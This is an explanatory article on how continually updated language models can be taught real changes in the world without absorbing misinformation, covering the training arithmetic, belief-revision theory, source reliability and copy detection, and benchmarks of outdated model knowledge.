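# Separating real changes in the world from misinformation when language models are continually updated

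## Why a true update and a false revision look alike to a model in training

A large language model learns many facts about the world by training to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Some of those facts go out of date, so developers can train the model further on newer text to teach it, for example, who now holds an office or what the current record in a sport is. But newer text also contains mistakes, rumours and deliberate lies, so developers have to update the model without teaching it these falsehoods, some of which contradict things it had right.

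Two documents show the difficulty. The first is an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in July 2026, *Keiko Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory* (2026), that Fujimori had taken office after winning a runoff by fewer than 50,000 votes. A model whose training data end earlier will name a different president. The second is a web page that gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace. Donald Trump spread a version of this in April 2011, telling morning talk shows that Obama's Kenyan grandmother had witnessed the birth there. PolitiFact rated the claim false, and later that month the White House released Obama's long-form Hawaiian birth certificate. The Los Angeles Times, in *Obama releases long-form birth certificate in move to end ‘sideshows’* (2011), noted that the theories had persisted "despite overwhelming evidence to the contrary".

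A reader who follows the news can easily judge either document, but the training procedure has no such background information. In both documents, the model had given the crucial word a low probability.

### How training stores a fact

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software computes a loss from the probability of the token that really came next:

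loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, a calculation of how the loss changes with each weight, gives that direction. Facts enter the weights because they help with prediction. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" has a lower loss on many documents. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, with no documents in the prompt.

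*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies this storage in small models trained on invented biographies, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. Following earlier work, the paper describes recall roughly as a lookup. Attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, combine the pieces of a person's name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act as a table that returns what the model has stored under that name.

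Entries in the table build up gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of partly trained models with one and seven billion parameters and slipped in passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. In the repeated conditions the model met each passage, or a paraphrase of it, ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. The probability of the invented facts jumped after each exposure and then partly faded, so that what remained was a sum of small gains less the forgetting in between. The passages were fiction throughout and the probabilities rose anyway. (They contradicted nothing that the model had stored, however, so the experiment is evidence about adding facts and not about replacing them.)

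In continual pretraining, developers train an existing model on newly collected text with the same next-word objective as before. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth* that such text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation, error and organised misinformation. Common filters look for spam or toxic language, so they would not catch a plausible sentence that gives someone the wrong birthplace.

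Without such updates, a model's information stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This cutoff is less sharp than the single date developers usually publish. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the event dates after which the answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had two drops in its average score, which was out of 2. The score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at February 2023, and to 0.05 at December 2024, close to the declared cutoff of January 2025. Separate stages of training may explain the two drops. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came at September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

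The data is part of the cause. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such gaps to imperfect removal of duplicate documents and to web crawls whose contents are older than the date of the crawl. A fresh crawl used to update a model will also include old pages that name Peru's former presidents as current ones. The new text therefore contradicts both itself and what the model has learned, and a page's collection date is a poor guide to when its statements were true.

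### Where truth drops out of the calculation

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each answer is a single token. A model gives probability 0.90 to the old answer and 0.001 to the new one. A document with the old answer produces a loss of about 0.1 at that token, and a document with the new answer a loss of about 6.9. Just before the model turns its raw scores into probabilities, the gradient of the loss for token *i* is

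p(i) − y(i)

where y(i) is 1 for the token in the document and 0 for every other token. A training step moves each score against its gradient. It therefore pushes the new answer up with a strength of 0.999 and the old answer down with a strength of 0.90. Now let the old answer be an earlier Peruvian president and the new one Fujimori, or let the old answer be Hawaii and the new one Kenya. The numbers are the same. The formula contains the model's probabilities and the token on the page, and it has no term for whether the page is right.

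Experiments with false text support the arithmetic. When Churina and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to settled questions, probability moved from the correct answer to the false one. The share of unclear responses stayed roughly level, so the models did not become less certain.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that, from the model's perspective, an update that contradicts its prior knowledge "looks the same as a false fact". The paper did not test this claim. Its experiments compared false outcomes of news events with true outcomes that the model already favoured, so they included no true update that contradicted the model. The argument is sound for the loss at the answer itself. It also explains why a large loss is a poor sign of valuable news. Text that surprises a model includes lies, and *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found that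 selecting text by surprise protected a model against them no better than selecting at random.

Training does not treat a true update and a false revision entirely alike, because documents contain more than the one disputed token and a model trains on many of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, but smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to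 the length of the texts. Consistency does not always protect an error, since the correct solution was favored over another false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation. These were small models doing algebra, and birthplaces may behave differently. Still, the result is discouraging, because pages that gave Obama a false birthplace mostly agreed on Kenya, whereas many different wrong birthplaces would have partly cancelled out.

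Training can also reward a model for detecting unreliable text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy world in which every document makes two statements, and either both are true or both are random. A model that can identify the type of document from the first statement will predict the second one better, so the next-word objective favours an internal signal of truthfulness. But the signal depends on comparing the first statement with what the model has already stored, and a true report of Fujimori's inauguration fails that comparison just as a false page would. Correct details elsewhere in the report, such as her father having governed Peru in the 1990s, may help the model recognise it as reliable, but a well-written false page also includes correct details.

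Prior knowledge also offers some resistance. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 artificial documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Conceivable falsehoods about recent events mostly withstood challenge afterwards. Claims that contradicted basic science were brittle. A model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The many other things the model has learned about gravity protect it here. It has less protection against false claims about Obama's birthplace or the name of Peru's president, because few other facts depend on them.

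### Stable facts, changing facts and three kinds of contradiction

An obvious remedy is to sort facts by whether they can change. The true answer stays the same for a stable fact, such as a birthplace or an atomic number, but depends on the date for a changing fact. Changing facts differ greatly in their change rate, the probability per year that the true answer changes. Fujimori is Peru's ninth president in a decade, by ABC News's count, so that office has a high change rate, and a model two years out of date will probably name the wrong president.

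*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) similarly divides facts into static and temporal, and adds disputable facts, where the answer depends on the viewpoint. These need separate treatment because no newer document can settle them.

Once facts are sorted into changing and stable ones, a developer could let new text overwrite only the changing ones. This rule is too strict as a general policy, although it gets both opening examples right. The number of soldiers who died in the American Civil War, for example, has not changed since 1865, but estimates of it have. For about a century, historians accepted a figure close to 620,000. A later estimate from a 1% sample of census records raised it to around 750,000. *New estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* then used the complete census returns and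 arrived at 698,000. A model under the strict rule would have kept the old number through both revisions.

Text that contradicts a model therefore comes in three kinds:

- A **true update** correctly reports that the answer to a changing fact is now different, as the report from Lima did.
- A **correction** rightly replaces an answer that had been wrong all along, though the world did not change.
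- A **false revision** wrongly gives a different answer, by error or by intent.

False revisions can also concern facts that do change, such as who is president. Roberto Sanchez, who lost the Peruvian runoff, challenged the count, and the electoral authorities dismissed his complaints. A rule that accepts every new answer about presidents would accept a page falsely stating that Sanchez had taken office. It is also not always clear at the time whether a text is a true update or a false revision. If 698,000 is about right, the estimate of 750,000 was closer to the truth than the figure it replaced, but still about 50,000 too high.

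### Two errors that pull against each other

A model can keep an old answer after the world has changed (a missed update) or adopt a false revision (an absorbed falsehood). Either error is easy to eliminate if we ignore the other.

Suppose 1,000 documents contradict a model, of which 700 are true updates and 300 are false revisions. If the developer trains on all of them and the model learns them all, it misses no updates but absorbs 300 falsehoods, whereas training on none of them avoids the falsehoods but misses all 700 updates. (Under either policy, corrections would be learned or missed along with the true updates.) The developer could instead score each document and train only on those above a threshold. If the score carries no information about truth, and the loss by itself carries very little, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. For example, training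 on a random half of the batch would miss about 350 updates and absorb about 150 falsehoods. To reduce both errors at once, the score must use something that differs between true and false documents.

Real systems come close to the cautious extreme. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* describes a gate that kept or undid each round of learning based only on whether old facts stayed stable. When half the incoming claims were false, it undid 94 rounds out of 100, so the model kept its old facts but learned few new ones. A model that nobody updates also keeps its old facts and learns no new ones, which is one reason chatbots sometimes deny real events.

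Letting new text change a model without restriction can also damage accurate knowledge the model already has. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on biographies of new people damaged what their models had stored about the old ones, within the first few hundred steps and before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing older training text into the update, a practice called replay, only partly helped. None of the new biographies contradicted the old ones, so accurate text can cause this kind of damage, and a wrong answer after an update does not prove that the model absorbed a falsehood.

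### Conflict in the weights and conflict in the prompt

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for two situations that call for different remedies. The first is conflict within a model's stored knowledge, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data was inconsistent. The second is conflict between stored knowledge and text supplied in the prompt. A user might paste in an article about Fujimori, or the system might use retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question is asked and adding them to the prompt. A classification by Xu and colleagues, which *Task Matters* (2025) adopts, adds conflict among the retrieved passages.

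Augenstein's group estimates conflict within a model's stored knowledge from how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly, and conflict with a supplied text from how far that text shifts the answers. Supplying an article in the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the old answer returns when the article is removed. While the article is in the prompt, the model can process its date, its publisher and any instruction to be sceptical together with the claim before answering. Training on the same article changes the weights whether or not the model would have rejected the claim when reading it in a prompt, and the change remains after the article is gone. A model that handles dubious pages well in its prompt may therefore still learn their claims in training, so experiments with prompts alone cannot establish how training will affect it.

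Evidence on how to separate true updates from false revisions comes from the theory of testimony, tests of time-sensitive knowledge, and experiments in which models read or train on contradicting text. Other researchers have tested checks on what a model is allowed to learn, compared retraining with retrieval, and recorded how deployed chatbots respond to recent news.

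## Theory: when a contradicting report should be believed

Philosophers and computer scientists studied how to absorb contradicting information long before language models existed. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of rules now known by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory. The rules treat a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. The person accepts each new sentence and, if it contradicts the set, gives up as little as possible of what they believed before.

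Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that no single set of such rules suits every purpose. They call it an update when a knowledge base is changed because the world has changed, as when a company raises Joe's salary by 5%, and a revision when it incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. Real changes in the world therefore call for an update, and corrections call for a revision.

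### The book and the magazine

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through the standard illustration in full. A room contains a table, a book and a magazine. An observer looks in and sees that exactly one of the two items is on the table, but the light is too poor to tell which. A robot then follows an instruction to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. The problem is to work out where the magazine is.

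Under the AGM rules, when the observer learns that the book is not on the table, she adds this to her beliefs because it is consistent with them. One of the two items was on the table, so she concludes that it is the magazine. But if the magazine had been on the floor all along, moving the book would not have put the magazine on the table. She should conclude that the magazine could be on the table or on the floor.

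Updating gives the right answer here because it treats each possible state of the room separately. If the book was on the table, the robot moved it and both items are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, the robot did nothing and the magazine is still there. The observer keeps both outcomes as possibilities. Revision instead deletes the states the new sentence rules out. That would have been correct if a friend with better eyesight had told her that the book was not on the table.

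How a model should update on a sentence depends on whether the sentence reports a change in the world or corrects an error. When Keiko Fujimori takes office in Peru, a model should change its answer about who is president and keep its answer about who signed last year's laws. If historians found that the archives had misnamed an earlier president, the model should change its answers about the past. If a page states only who the president is, the model has to work out which kind of change to make.

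Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for updating are rather permissive. Aravanis shows that some procedures satisfy all of them and still imply that the magazine is on the table, and proposes a further rule that an update must leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. Training breaks this rule too. For example, training small models on new biographies damaged what they had stored about other people.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, find that much of the difference between revision and updating comes from the language used to describe the world. Revision works even in a changing world, as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed. For example, moving a block off a table doesn't change whether "At time 0 the block is on the table" is true. They show that if every sentence includes a time, updating comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules. Similarly, the fact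 that Fujimori took office as Peru's president in July 2026 will stay true when the presidency changes again, and it doesn't contradict an older article about her predecessor. If a model stored its facts with their dates, most true updates would add facts rather than replace them.

Neither theory helps decide whether to believe a new report. Both require the new sentence to be among the beliefs afterwards, whoever said it, so they would accept a false report too. Friedman and Halpern call the underlying assumption strong because it means that an observation carries no information beyond the fact that it should be believed.

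### What counts as rational for a language model

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats model editing as a case of belief revision. Model editing means changing a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, usually with a few steps of training. The paper describes twelve open problems with editing, several of which apply equally to continual pretraining.

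A typical model edit consists of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", without context such as a source or evidence. A person who heard this would want to know who said it and why. Ordinary documents have some context, though a model has to learn to use it.

Another problem is deciding how readily a model should accept new claims. If everyone trusted a claim, we would want the model to adopt it however badly it clashed with the model's existing beliefs. We also want models to resist false claims from untrustworthy people. Evaluations of editing do not distinguish these cases. Almost all of them measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one, so a high score shows that the method is good at making a model give false answers. Earlier work cited by Hase and colleagues found that this is easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

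It is also unclear why training should teach a model to revise its beliefs rationally. Pretraining text is static, and so are the human labels used later to encourage truthful answers, so neither stage requires a model to take in new information sensibly over time. But the paper notes some evidence on the other side, which is that models in fine-tuning sometimes learn more from data that have proved useful for predicting other data.

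Even when a claim is certainly true, it may be unclear what else follows from it. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among these possibilities, so a test has no agreed answer for grading the model.

To get round this, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answers could be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's likely occupation depended on where they had studied. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences until it had memorised more than 90% of 100,000 facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which computes exact probabilities from counts, to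 the same sentences. Then they edited facts in the language model and gave the Bayesian model the edited facts as additional observations.

After editing, the language model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. It agreed with the Bayesian model in only 1% of the cases where the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question. In one example, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that change.

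The model was small and the experiment used only one editing method, so a larger model might do better. The Bayesian standard is also limited, because it counts sentences without regard to when they appeared and so describes how to revise beliefs about a world that doesn't change. For facts that do change, such as who holds an office, the calculation needs to include time.

### The probability that a fact has changed

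A common way to include it is a survival function, which gives the probability that something true when last observed is still true. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), a survey of the logical and probabilistic approaches, gives the classical form, in which this probability falls exponentially with time. If *h* is the change rate and *t* is the number of years since the stored answer was known to be right, then before any report arrives

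P(changed) = 1 − exp(−h·t)

An office with *h* = 0.2 has an 18% chance of having changed hands after one year. (The chance over a year is slightly less than *h*, because *h* is here a continuous rate. For slow-changing facts the two are almost equal.)

Now a source reports a change. Bayes' rule gives the effect most simply in odds, meaning the probability that the fact changed divided by the probability that it did not:

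odds after the report = odds before × P(report if changed) / P(report if not changed)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the source would publish the report with probability 0.9 if the change were real and 0.01 if it were not. The ratio is then 90. For the office, the odds before the report are 0.181/0.819, or 0.221. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 19.9, or a probability of about 95%.

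A birthplace has a change rate of zero, so the formula would give a prior of zero and no amount of evidence could ever move it. That would repeat the mistake of the strict rule that kept the old count of Civil War dead. The prior also needs to allow for the possibility that the stored answer was wrong all along. If that possibility has probability *e*, the full prior is

P(stored answer is now wrong) = 1 − (1 − e)·exp(−h·t)

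For a well-documented birthplace, we might set *e* at 0.0001. One report then raises the probability to about 0.9%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 45%. The table gives other cases with the same likelihood ratio.

| Fact | Before any report | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, *e* = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 45% |
| Office with *h* = 0.2, one day later | 0.05% | 4.7% | 82% |
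| Office with *h* = 0.2, one year later | 18% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Office with *h* = 0.8, one year later | 55% | 99% | 99.99% |

The last row is roughly Peru's presidency, where a model should doubt its stored answer after a year even if it has read nothing new. Historical estimates belong at the other end of the range for *e*. If we thought there was a 30% chance that the accepted number of Civil War dead was wrong, one report of this quality would be enough to make us 97% sure of it. (It would still be a separate question whether the new number was right.)

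The probability a model should require before adopting the new answer depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If absorbing a falsehood is ten times as harmful as missing an update, the new answer should have a probability above about 91%. A single report is enough for the office after one year, whereas the birthplace needs three independent reports, which bring the probability to 98.6%.

All of this requires estimates of *h* and *e*, and researchers have measured both how often facts change and whether models can roughly estimate this. The likelihood ratio is harder to estimate. The figure of 0.01 is the chance that one particular source publishes a false report, but a web crawl contains millions of sources. The chance that at least one of them names a false birthplace for a famous politician is close to 1, so finding such a page somewhere in the crawl is almost no evidence that its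 claim is true.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If the source in the example would report a real change with probability 0.9, its silence multiplies the odds of a change by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. If one source reports that the office with *h* = 0.2 has changed hands during the year and another, equally good and independent, does not, the probability of a change falls from 95% to 67%. Next-token training has no direct equivalent of this step, because the loss is computed only on articles that were written.

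### Why copied reports do not count twice

The second report about the birthplace was strong evidence because it was independent. If the second source had just republished whatever the first one published, it would have repeated the claim whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 0.9%, even after a hundred such copies.

Usually we do not know whether a source copied. Suppose that with probability *c* the second source repeats the first, and otherwise it reports independently. Once the first report has appeared, the likelihood ratio of the second is

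[c + (1 − c)·0.9] / [c + (1 − c)·0.01]

With no chance of copying, this ratio is 90, and the probability of a wrong birthplace after both reports is 45%. With a 10% chance of copying, the ratio falls to 8.3 and the probability to 7%. With a 50% chance, the ratio is less than 2. Even a small chance of copying removes most of the second report's value as evidence, because a source is much more likely to repeat another's mistake than to make the same mistake independently.

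False news does spread in this way. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines as examples. A training procedure that treats every document as independent evidence counts each reprint of the obituary as further evidence that Jobs had died. Removing duplicate documents from the training data helps with exact reprints, but it can miss rewritten articles, which add no more evidence than reprints do.

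### Using what is known about how facts change

A constant change rate is only a rough description, and for some facts we know much more. According to *Reasoning About Action and Change*, the simple survival equation no longer fits once we have information about events that could affect the fact.

Terms of office are the clearest case. Suppose a president with a fixed four-year term has a 2% chance per year of leaving early. One year into the term, a single report of a successor, with the same likelihood ratio of 90, is only about 65% likely to be right. The same report is 99% likely to be right if it arrives just after the term ends, following an election that the president had an even chance of losing.

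Other facts can change in only one direction. The 100-metre world record can only fall, so a page announcing a slower time as the new record is not a true update. Dead people do not come back to life. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules require every consistent update to succeed, but the same survey notes that one may want to reject an update from dead to alive. Friedman and Halpern say the standard theories cannot handle changes such as death or the breaking of a glass vase.

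These constraints apply to the world, but a model's beliefs about the world may be wrong. If a model had learned from the early obituary of Steve Jobs that he was dead, and ruled out any change from dead to alive, it would have rejected every accurate report that he was alive until he died. Sports authorities also sometimes annul a record after a failed drug test, and the recognised time then goes back up. A constraint should therefore rule out the true update but still allow the correction, so the formula should set *h* to zero for the forbidden change and keep *e* above zero.

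### Why one recency weighting cannot suit every fact

Developers could give all newer documents more influence than older ones, which avoids having to estimate anything about individual facts. A simple version of this method, called recency weighting, uses a half-life. With a half-life of three months, a document from three months ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from six months ago counts a quarter as much.

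Suppose an official held an office for eight years, during which 1,000 documents a year named them as the current holder. A successor took over four months ago, and documents have named the successor at a rate of 900 a year since then. The crawl therefore contains 8,000 documents for the old answer and 300 for the new one. If every document counted equally, the new answer would not catch up until almost nine years after the change.

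Another example is a stable fact, such as a birthplace, that a steady 1,000 documents a year have stated correctly for a very long time. In the past week, 500 documents have given a false answer. The weighted count for each answer is the sum of its documents' weights. A simplified model that adopts the answer with the larger weighted count gives the following results.

| Half-life | Old officeholder | Successor | True birthplace | False birthplace |
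|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 143 | 196 | 361 | 487 |
| 4 months | 240 | 216 | 481 | 490 |
| 6 months | 454 | 240 | 721 | 493 |
| 12 months | 1,141 | 268 | 1,443 | 497 |

No half-life gets both facts right. The model accepts the successor only if the half-life is shorter than about 3.7 months, and it keeps the true birthplace only if the half-life is longer than about 4.1 months. At three months it accepts the false birthplace, at six months it misses the change of office, and at four months it makes both errors.

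One response is to give each fact its own half-life, based on its change rate. This would protect the birthplace, whose half-life would be infinite, but it would help less with the office. With *h* = 0.2, weighting each document about the office by the chance that its statement was still true would give a half-life of about three and a half years, and the old officeholder would win by 3,733 to 290.

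The underlying trouble is that counting treats the old documents as votes against the successor. They were correct when their authors wrote them, and they are what we would expect to find whether or not the office later changed hands. Only documents written after the supposed change bear on whether it happened. With dates attached to the statements, as in Friedman and Halpern's treatment, the 8,000 old documents and the 300 new ones are compatible. The documents about the birthplace still conflict, because a person has only one birthplace at any date. Dates therefore help to distinguish the two cases in a way that a discount for age cannot. (Experiments have tested how the order and dating of text affect real training, which is more complicated than a vote.)

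### Estimating sources, copying and changes together

Dates do not show which recent documents to trust. Database researchers use the term "truth discovery" for finding the right value when sources disagree. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for facts that change over time. It takes a history of what each source said and when, and estimates the quality of the sources, which ones copied from others, and when each fact changed.

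It describes a source's quality with three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of real changes that the source picks up.
- **Exactness** is high if the source rarely changes its entry to a wrong value.
- **Freshness** describes how quickly the source picks up the changes that it does catch.

A single accuracy score would combine errors caused by slow updating with errors caused by carelessness. A careful source that updates slowly may have as many wrong entries today as a careless one that updates quickly, but a new entry from the careful source deserves much more trust.

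The measures also show how much evidence an unchanged entry provides. In the paper's model, it multiplies the odds that a change occurred by 1 − cp, where c is the source's coverage and p is the share of the changes it covers that it would have caught by now. The paper estimated these quantities for restaurant websites in Manhattan. MenuPages had a coverage of 0.66 and caught 85% of the changes it covered by the first weekly check, so an unchanged entry there multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.44. For DiningGuide both numbers were 0.10, so an unchanged entry multiplies the odds by 0.99 and is almost no evidence that the restaurant is still open.

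To detect copying, the program compares the histories of two sources. A source that always follows another may be copying it or may just be slow, so Dong and colleagues look for coincidences that would be unlikely between independent sources, such as shared mistakes, or a source adopting a value after it has gone out of date. They use a hidden Markov model, a standard method for inferring a sequence of unseen states from visible behaviour. The states represent whether the sources are independent or one copies the other, and whether a copier is copying at that moment, since a source may copy for a while and then do its own research.

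A rough calculation with the paper's formulas shows why shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. Suppose an independent source makes a wrong entry 5% of the time and has 100 wrong values to choose from. The chance that it makes one particular mistake is 0.0005. A copier that reproduces 80% of what it sees would repeat that mistake about 80% of the time, 1,600 times as often. If an independent source would make a given correct entry 68% of the time, the same copier would make it about 94% of the time, only 1.4 times as often. One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 23 shared correct entries. The calculation assumes that mistakes are scattered over many wrong values. When a popular rumour is the only source of wrong values, as with Obama and Kenya, agreement is weaker evidence about who copied from whom, though it is still poor evidence for the claim.

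Judging the sources and finding the true history depend on each other, so the program starts with default values and repeats the estimates in turn until the histories stop changing. In the paper's invented example, five sources list where a researcher worked, and three of them list Wisconsin first. One of the three had copied from another, and the third had copied from the copier, so all three entries came from one mistake. The first round of estimates accepted Wisconsin. By the third round, the program had discounted the copies and found the right history, which was the University of Washington followed by Google from 2005.

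The main real-world test used 12 restaurant websites, which the researchers crawled once a week for eight weeks in early 2009. The researchers telephoned all 467 restaurants that at least one site had dropped and found that 280 had closed. In the table, precision is the share of supposed closures that were real, and recall is the share of real closures that the method found. The F-measure combines the two.

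| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe any site that drops a restaurant | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Require two sites to drop it | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Vote among the sites | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Estimate source quality | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Estimate source quality and copying | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first two rows show the familiar trade-off between the two errors. Believing every site means accepting 187 false closures, while requiring a second site misses about two thirds of the real ones. Estimating source quality does much better than either. Voting has a serious flaw that the table does not show, despite its respectable results there. Most restaurants appeared on only a few sites, so voting recognised just 1,192 of the 5,269 restaurants in the data as ever having existed, compared with 5,186 for the full method.

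Detecting copying added little in this test and more than doubled the running time, from about 11 minutes to 23. Detection may matter more where copying is heavier. In simulations with 10 independent sources and 80 copiers, the complete method, which also allowed for delays in publishing, reduced errors in the estimated histories by 69% compared with voting. But when the simulated facts had only two possible values, correcting for copying without estimating source quality was sometimes worse than a simple baseline that did neither.

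Applying this to language models would take considerable work. The restaurant data were already lists, with a known source for every entry and a new observation each week. A developer would have to extract claims from running text, recognise when two documents are about the same person or office, and keep track of publishers across successive crawls. Scale is another obstacle. *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that existing ways of accounting for copying could slow truth discovery by a factor of ten to a hundred, and looks for faster ones. A developer could reduce the work by checking only claims that contradict the model's stored knowledge, starting with facts that change too rarely for a single report to be believed.

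## Tests of whether models know what is true now

Before updating a model, a developer needs to know which of its answers are out of date. Researchers test for this with questions about changing facts, such as who leads a country or which club a footballer plays for.

Most of these tests start from a timeline. Wikidata lets editors attach a start date and an end date to a statement, so its entry for an office can list every holder and the dates of each term. Researchers turn the timeline into dated questions ("Who was president of Peru in 2023?") and undated ones ("Who is president of Peru?"). They then check whether the model's answer is right for the date in question, right only for some other date, or not in the timeline. Other tests use facts that changed between two versions of a Wikipedia article, or questions written from each day's news, as Daily Oracle does.

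*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced TempLAMA, an early test with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions about the years 2010 to 2020. TemporalWiki (2022) tracked changes between successive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata. FreshQA used 600 hand-written questions with regularly updated answers.

Newer tests are designed to separate outdated answers from other mistakes. They record both the old and new answers and include, as controls, similar facts that did not change. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) compares ten earlier tests, only two of which do both. Its own test does both for a single event, Vietnam's redrawing of its provinces in 2025.

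The answer key can also be out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual questions to estimate the parameter counts of models whose developers do not disclose them. An audit in its appendix found that about 75% of its Wikidata questions about company headquarters had outdated answers. Wikidata still placed Roku, which makes streaming devices, in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model that answered San Jose would have been marked wrong. Missing dates also make Wikidata statements ambiguous. According to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026), a statement without dates may describe something that can never change, something that has been true for as long as its subject has existed, or something that happens to be true now.

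### Stale answers and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat each fact as a function of time. For an office, the function returns whoever held it on date *t*:

answer(fact, t) = holder i, where start(i) ≤ t < end(i)

The value stays constant during a term and jumps when the next one begins. A fact has drifted, for a particular model, if

answer(fact, cutoff) ≠ answer(fact, now)

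Peru's presidency has therefore drifted for a model with a cutoff in 2025, but not for one whose training data run to August 2026.

The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. A program compared each answer with the timeline and sorted the answers into five knowledge states, leaving some unclassified. The examples in the table come from Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff.

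| State | Has the fact drifted? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (really Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone already replaced by the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (really Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (really Shapiro) |
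| Confabulation | Yes | A name found nowhere in the timeline | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (really Jelavić) |

The obsolete-current answer is an ordinary missed update, since the model gives the last answer its training data could have supported. Stale recall is a different problem. Tuchel had left the club before Llama 2's cutoff, so ruling him out may not have required more recent training data.

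Invented answers, which matched no holder, were much more common than stale recalls or answers naming the holder at the cutoff. Llama 2 gave 1,219 wrong answers about drifted facts that fell into the last three states. Of these, 864 (71%) were invented, 190 were stale recalls and 165 named the holder at the cutoff. In the other five models, the invented share ranged from 52% to 86%. Many of the questions were too obscure for models of this size. In five of the six models, more than half of all answers were wrong even though the right answer predated the cutoff, so outdated training data was not the main reason they failed.

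The kind of error matters because a developer can trace a stale name, which was once right, to old text, whereas an invented name has no such source. A reader cannot easily tell them apart. On average, the model was less confident about stale answers than correct ones. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for inventions. But the ranges overlap a lot, so a filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale recalls, and 31% of them came with more confidence than the median correct answer.

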